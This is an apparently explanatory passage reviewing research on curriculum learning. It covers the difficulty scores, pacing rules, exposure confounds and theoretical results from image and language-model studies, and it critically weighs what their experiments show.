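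Li and colleagues relate this to the average probability that the models gave to the training text before fine-tuning, which was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medicine and 0.01 for the puzzles. When a model already predicts most of the text well, an improbable token is often an arbitrary choice of words or a mistake, and the model loses little by ignoring it. In the puzzles, nearly every token was improbable, including the ones the model needed to learn, and a weight of 0.01 would have left it with almost nothing to learn from.

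## What the split means for curriculum learning

A curriculum controls when examples of each difficulty enter training. To set one up, a trainer chooses a difficulty score, an order (easy first or hard first) and a pace for adding new examples. These choices also determine each example's total exposure, which is how much training it has received by the end.

Exposure is easy to overlook. Suppose a trainer spends the first half of training on the easier half of a dataset and the second half on all of it. The easy examples then get 75% of the training and the hard ones 25%, as if each easy example had three times the weight. If this beats ordinary training, the order may be responsible, but so may the weights. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* therefore describes sampling and weighting with one quantity, the expected contribution of example x at stage t:

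π_t(x) ∝ p_t(x) · w_t(x),

where p_t is the probability of drawing the example and w_t is its weight in the loss. In these terms, a schedule can admit harder and harder examples while the average difficulty of its training falls, if it gives the new ones little weight.

### Controlled tests on photographs

The idea became widely known through *Curriculum Learning* by Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009). Weinshall and Amir (2018) note in *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* that Bengio and colleagues designed their curricula by hand for each task. Designing curricula by hand is often impractical for large datasets.

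Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, tested two automatic difficulty scores. For the transfer score, they passed each image through a network already trained on ImageNet, trained a simple classifier on the resulting features, and ranked the images by the classifier's confidence. For the self-taught score, they trained a network normally, ranked the images by its confidence, and retrained it from scratch.

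In their main pacing rule, the batch at step i comes from the easiest

g(i) = min(s · c^⌊i/k⌋, 1) · N

of the N images. Here s is the starting share, c is the growth factor and k is the number of steps between increases. With s = 10%, c = 2 and k = 100, the network trains on the easiest 10% for 100 steps, then on 20%, 40% and 80%, and finally on everything. Each subset keeps the original balance of classes, because otherwise the early batches would contain few images from the hard classes.

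Hacohen and Weinshall compared this curriculum with ordinary training and with two controls that used the same pacing rule, one with the hardest images first and one with the images in random order. The random control matters because starting with few images has its own effect, similar to raising the learning rate. They therefore tuned the learning rate separately for each condition. They point out that *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (Weinshall, Cohen and Amir, 2018) did not do this, and that a poor choice of learning rate might explain its gains.

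The main test used 3,000 photographs of small mammals in five classes, with 50 repetitions. When the transfer score was used to order examples from easy to hard, the network learned faster than with ordinary training and ended at a higher accuracy. Random order with the same pacing did about as well as ordinary training, so the gain came from the score, not the pacing. The same network also benefited from the curriculum on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, and more on CIFAR-100, the harder of the two. Hacohen and Weinshall suggest that the gain is smaller on easy tasks because ordinary batches already contain enough easy examples.

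Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found no such benefit in a much larger search. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, they ranked images by the consistency score, which is based on held-out accuracy, and tried 180 pacing schedules each with easy-first, hard-first and random ordering. They trained a ResNet-50 three times with each of these 540 curricula, for 35,200 steps (about 100 epochs).

A search this large produces an apparent winner even if curricula have no effect. If 180 schedules are equally good and their results vary by chance, the best result will typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur gave ordinary training the same advantage by running it 540 times, dividing the runs into 180 groups of three, and taking the best group. None of the orders did significantly better than that group on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the best average on CIFAR-10 came from a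 random order. But they used the same initial learning rate throughout, so they did not test whether a curriculum with its own learning rate would have done better.

Easy-first order did help when training was short or labels were wrong. These are the results for CIFAR-100:

| Training | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17,600 steps (50 epochs) | Original | No order helps |
| 1,760 steps (5 epochs) | Original | Easy-first helps |
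| 352 steps (1 epoch) | Original | Easy-first helps, and so does random order |
| 35,200 steps (100 epochs) | 20% to 80% wrong | Easy-first helps by a large margin |

Random order succeeded at 352 steps, so part of the gain there came from repeating a smaller set of images. Many of the best schedules at that length started with a small set and kept it small for much of training.

The gain with wrong labels came more from pruning than from order. Some schedules in the search never reached the full dataset. With 20% of the labels wrong, the best schedules trained on only the easiest 80% of the images from start to finish, ignoring the mislabelled images altogether. With 60% wrong, the best schedules did the same with the easiest 40%. This was not possible with 40% wrong, because no schedule in the search held the share at 60%.

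The pattern was the same on larger photographs of food. Easy-first order made no significant difference in full training, but it helped when training lasted five epochs and when it used a dataset of 310,000 images with noisy labels.

### Ideal difficulty and current difficulty

Weinshall and Amir offer a theory of why easy examples might speed up learning and why methods that favour hard examples can also work. They distinguish an example's ideal difficulty, which depends on its loss under the best possible model of the chosen kind, from its current difficulty, which depends on its loss under the model at the current point in training.

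They begin with linear regression on squared error, where the best parameters are w̄ and the current ones are w. The ideal difficulty is Ψ = |x·w̄ − y|. Progress is the expected fall in the squared distance between w and w̄ after one step on an example of that difficulty:

progress = 4 (ηA − η²B − η²Ψ² E‖x‖²).

A and B depend on the inputs and on how far w is from w̄, but not on Ψ. Progress therefore falls as ideal difficulty rises, whatever the learning rate η.

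For example, suppose a model predicts a single number. The ideal prediction is 1, the current prediction is 0, and each step moves the prediction one-fifth of the way to the label.

| Label | Ideal error | Current error | New prediction | New distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −2 | 3 | 2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

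The squared distance starts at 1. If labels are equally likely to be too high or too low, it falls on average to 0.64 for an ideal error of 0 and to 0.65 for an ideal error of 0.5, but stays at 1.00 for an ideal error of 3. So on average the model learns fastest from examples that are easy for the ideal model. Of two labels with the same ideal error, the one with the larger current error gives more progress, so a label of 1.5 is better than 0.5, and 4 is better than −2. But current error is a poor guide on its own, since the label −2 has a larger current error than the label 1 and moves the model in the wrong direction.

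Weinshall and Amir prove both results for linear regression, but the result about current difficulty holds only for small steps and under a condition on the data. They also prove that if ideal difficulty is not held fixed, there are always models for which progress falls as current loss rises. In their proof, these models are close to the best one, and their remaining errors are mostly noise.

The theory assumes that label errors are equally common in both directions and, in effect, that inputs are distributed the same way at every level of difficulty. It therefore covers examples that are hard because their labels are noisy, but not examples that are hard because their inputs are rare. The advantage of easy examples also shrinks as the step size gets smaller. In the example above, an ideal error of 1 reduces progress by 11%, but it would reduce progress by only 1% if each step moved the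 prediction one-fiftieth of the way.

For classification with the hinge loss, the results are similar but need more conditions. Let θ be the angle between the current parameters and the best ones. When θ is below 90°, the theorem guarantees an advantage for easier examples only among those with an ideal loss above 1 − cos θ. Weinshall and Amir's claim that this includes almost all examples with a nonzero ideal loss is true only when θ is small. At 60° the cutoff is 0.5, and near 90° the theorem covers only examples that the ideal classifier gets wrong.

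Even so, the distinction explains how easy-first and hard-first methods can both succeed. AdaBoost gives more weight to examples that are hard for the current model, while a curriculum starts with examples that are easy for a better model. An atypical example such as R can fit both descriptions, because the current model has not learned it yet but the ideal model predicts it well. A mislabelled example such as S is hard for both models.

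Weinshall and Amir also predict when each approach should work better. With noisy labels, examples that are hard for the current model tend to be hard for the ideal one too, so it helps to favour examples with low current loss, as self-paced learning does. When the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, it should help to favour examples with high current loss.

Nobody can compute the ideal difficulty in practice, because it requires the model that training is meant to find. Hacohen and Weinshall's scores are substitutes for it, one from a model trained on other data and one from an earlier run. Using an earlier run is risky when labels are wrong, because the network may have memorised them. Reducible loss is the current model's loss minus that of a reference model trained on held-out data. It rises with the first loss and falls with the second, which is consistent with the theory, but the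 theory does not imply that subtraction is the right way to combine them.

In these convex problems, ordinary training reaches the best model anyway, so a curriculum can only change how quickly training gets there. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the order of examples could also affect the final model.

### Exact results for small networks

Physicists have studied how the order of training examples affects networks simple enough for exact calculation. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) shows that when every training example is new, a curriculum speeds up learning but barely changes the final result. The benefit depends on the inputs having many irrelevant dimensions, and either easy-first or hard-first order can help, depending on the settings.

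Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best order of training examples for a model of this type. Half of each input determines the label and the other half is irrelevant. In easy examples the irrelevant half is all zeros, and in hard ones it is random noise. The network sees equal numbers of both and has to do well on both at the end of training. To do so, it needs to align its weights on the relevant half with the true rule and keep its weights on the irrelevant half small.

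With a constant learning rate and no regularisation, training on hard examples first gave better alignment, while training on easy examples first gave smaller irrelevant weights. The best order went from easy to hard and back to easy, and had a lower final error than both. This is probably because the irrelevant inputs are zero on easy examples, so the final easy stage can improve the alignment without changing the irrelevant weights.

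The best order depended on the other training settings. With strong regularisation, which shrinks the irrelevant weights by itself, training on the hard examples first worked best. When Mignacco and Mori optimised the learning rate together with the order, easy-first was best in every case they tried, and the error was much lower than with any constant learning rate. The best learning rate dropped sharply at the switch from easy to hard examples. The easy-hard-easy order also beat both simple orders when they trained a convolutional network on a cluttered version of CIFAR-10.

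In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a different setting, in which a language model repeatedly answers questions and trains only on its correct answers. A better model therefore has more answers to learn from in the next round. They proved that moving from easy to hard questions gives a better performance guarantee than a fixed mixture if the difficulty levels are moderately far apart, the starting model is good enough and there are enough questions. But the guarantees are lower bounds, so a better guarantee does not ensure a better model. The proof also assumes that the order of difficulty does not change as the model trains.

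### Several scores, two orders and three language models

Few experiments vary the difficulty score while keeping everything else fixed. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, did this for supervised fine-tuning. They sorted 20,000 mathematics problems with worked answers by each of ten measures, in ascending and descending order. They then trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on the resulting curricula, which differed only in the order of the problems.

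The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for two of the measures, the number of reasoning steps in the solution and the perplexity of the model's own answers.

| Model | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first | Lowest perplexity first | Highest perplexity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Mistral | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemma | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 52.2% |

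Llama did better starting with the hard problems when difficulty was measured by reasoning steps, but with the easy ones when it was measured by perplexity. Mistral did better starting with the hard problems under both measures. The best order also depended on the test. Gemma did slightly better on GSM8K after training on the longest solutions first, but on the harder MATH problems it scored 25.8% with the shortest first and 19.5% with the longest first.

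Jia and colleagues conclude that no curriculum is best everywhere, and the table supports this. They also suggest that stronger models benefit from easy-first order on simple tasks, while hard-first order works better for weaker models and harder tasks. Their results for reasoning steps don't fit this pattern. Llama, which had the highest accuracy on GSM8K with shuffled data, gained most there from hard-first order, but did slightly better on MATH with easy-first order.

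Many of the smaller differences are probably noise. Each test had 512 problems, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Ten measures, two orders, three models and five tests also give 300 results from which to pick striking ones. The tables seem to contain errors as well, since Mistral's results in ascending order are identical on all five tests for the pass rate and its variance.

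The labels also need care, because Jia and colleagues call an order "forward" if the measure's value rises, even when a high value means an easy problem. When the measure is the gap between a model's two most likely tokens, their "reverse" curriculum therefore starts with the problems on which the model is most confident.

### Order with exposure held fixed

In the tests on photographs, the curricula changed both the order in which the model saw the images and how often it saw them, because images introduced earlier were also used more. In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tried to separate the two effects using 12 artificial tasks with 33 ways of varying difficulty. In one task, the model reads a string of 32 bits and reports whether the first few contain an odd or even number of ones. The easiest level uses only the first bit, and the hardest uses the first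 five.

Their curriculum gradually changes the share of each batch that comes from each level, moving from mostly easy examples through the middle levels to mostly hard ones. The path comes from optimal transport theory, which studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability mass. With three levels, the halfway point between all-easy and all-hard is a batch of medium examples, whereas simply blending the two ends would give half easy and half hard.

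To isolate the effect of order, they compared this curriculum with two controls that gave each level the same total exposure. One used a constant mixture, and the other ran the curriculum in reverse. On the hardest level, easy-to-hard training beat hard-to-easy in 92 of 99 combinations of task, type of difficulty and training budget. It also beat the constant mixture on that level, but the constant mixture did better on the easiest level, and overall averages could be similar.

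This is good evidence that the order of examples matters separately from exposure, but it doesn't prove that easy examples prepare a model for hard ones. An easy-to-hard run ends with hard examples, and networks tend to do best on what they have seen recently. Recency alone could therefore raise accuracy on the hard levels and lower it on the easy ones. It is less likely to explain why the hard-to-easy order often did outright harm.

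The next table compares the curriculum with ordinary training on equal shares of every level, averaged over the 33 types of difficulty.

| Training budget | Ordinary, all levels | Curriculum, all levels | Ordinary, hardest level | Curriculum, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.6% | 56.6% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 79.7% | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Large | 92.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% | 89.7% |

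The curriculum hardly changed overall accuracy but raised accuracy on the hardest level by 4 to 6 percentage points, so it would mainly benefit someone who cares about the hardest problems.

A setting called τ controlled how strongly training concentrated on the easiest level at the start and on the hardest at the end. With five levels, the hardest makes up 64% of the final batches at τ = 1 and almost all of them at τ = 0.1. Moving from easy to hard at a moderate pace worked well when this concentration was mild, but when it was very strong, training could collapse if the pace was too fast or too slow.

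These tasks suit a curriculum unusually well. In the bit task, each level contains the rule for the level before it, so easy examples teach part of what the network needs for hard ones. An easy photograph of a dog doesn't obviously help a network in this way with a blurred photograph of a ship. Shin and Alvarez-Melis found much weaker effects when they fine-tuned pretrained models on real data, where difficulty labels were also noisier.

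### Difficulty as a step between models

In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) define a problem's difficulty by how strong a model must be to solve it. They rank models from weakest to strongest and call a problem "transitional" at level k if every model below level k fails it and every model from level k upwards solves it. With four models, a problem that only the two strongest solve is transitional, but one that only the weakest and the strongest solve is not.

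The rule is so strict that a problem can fail it by chance. If three weak models each solve a problem 10% of the time and three strong ones each solve it 90% of the time, the problem meets the rule only when all the weak models fail and all the strong ones succeed. With one answer from each model, that happens only 53% of the time. The definition also leaves out problems that none of the models can solve.

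Inamdar and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K with three series of models. The first was a set of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the second was six checkpoints from one model's training, and the third was a single model with between 0 and 16 worked examples in its prompt. In each case, they trained a weak model on the transitional problems from the lowest level to the highest, spending equal time on each level.

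This order worked better than random or reverse order on the same problems, though the gain was smaller with the third series. It also beat ordinary training on all the data, as well as curricula based on problem length, number of reasoning steps and the number of models in the series that solved each problem.

The comparison with the number of successful models is the most informative about the score. That count ranks transitional problems exactly as the levels do, because a lower level means that more models succeed. The new definition therefore does not improve the ranking of these problems, so its advantage must come from which problems it leaves out or how much training time each level gets. Leaving out problems with erratic results may remove problems with lucky guesses or wrong answer keys, which would make the method partly a form of pruning.

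### Curriculum results as evidence about a score

A curriculum's failure to improve training is weak evidence that its difficulty score is wrong. The consistency score comes from thousands of training runs and is good at finding mislabelled images, yet no order based on it helped in ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Mignacco and Mori set the difficulty themselves in their model, so the score could not be wrong, but easy-first order was still not the best at a constant learning rate.

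A curriculum's success can be better evidence about its difficulty score, but beating ordinary training is not enough, because the gain can come from the curriculum's pace, its exposure or a change in the effective learning rate. If the curriculum also beats a random order with the same pace, the score must contain some useful information, though perhaps only about which labels are wrong. To show that one score is better than another, an experiment has to keep the order, pace, exposure and tuning the same for both. Published results rarely allow this comparison. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* classifies 107 strategies from 90 papers and finds that they mix different notions of difficulty, different schedules and different aims, such as filtering out bad data.

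Even a fair comparison would test whether a ranking is useful for scheduling, not whether it measures learning difficulty. Llama's best result on GSM8K came from training on the longest solutions first. That could be because it helps to start with hard problems, or because long solutions teach a base model early to write out its reasoning, whether or not the problems are hard for it.
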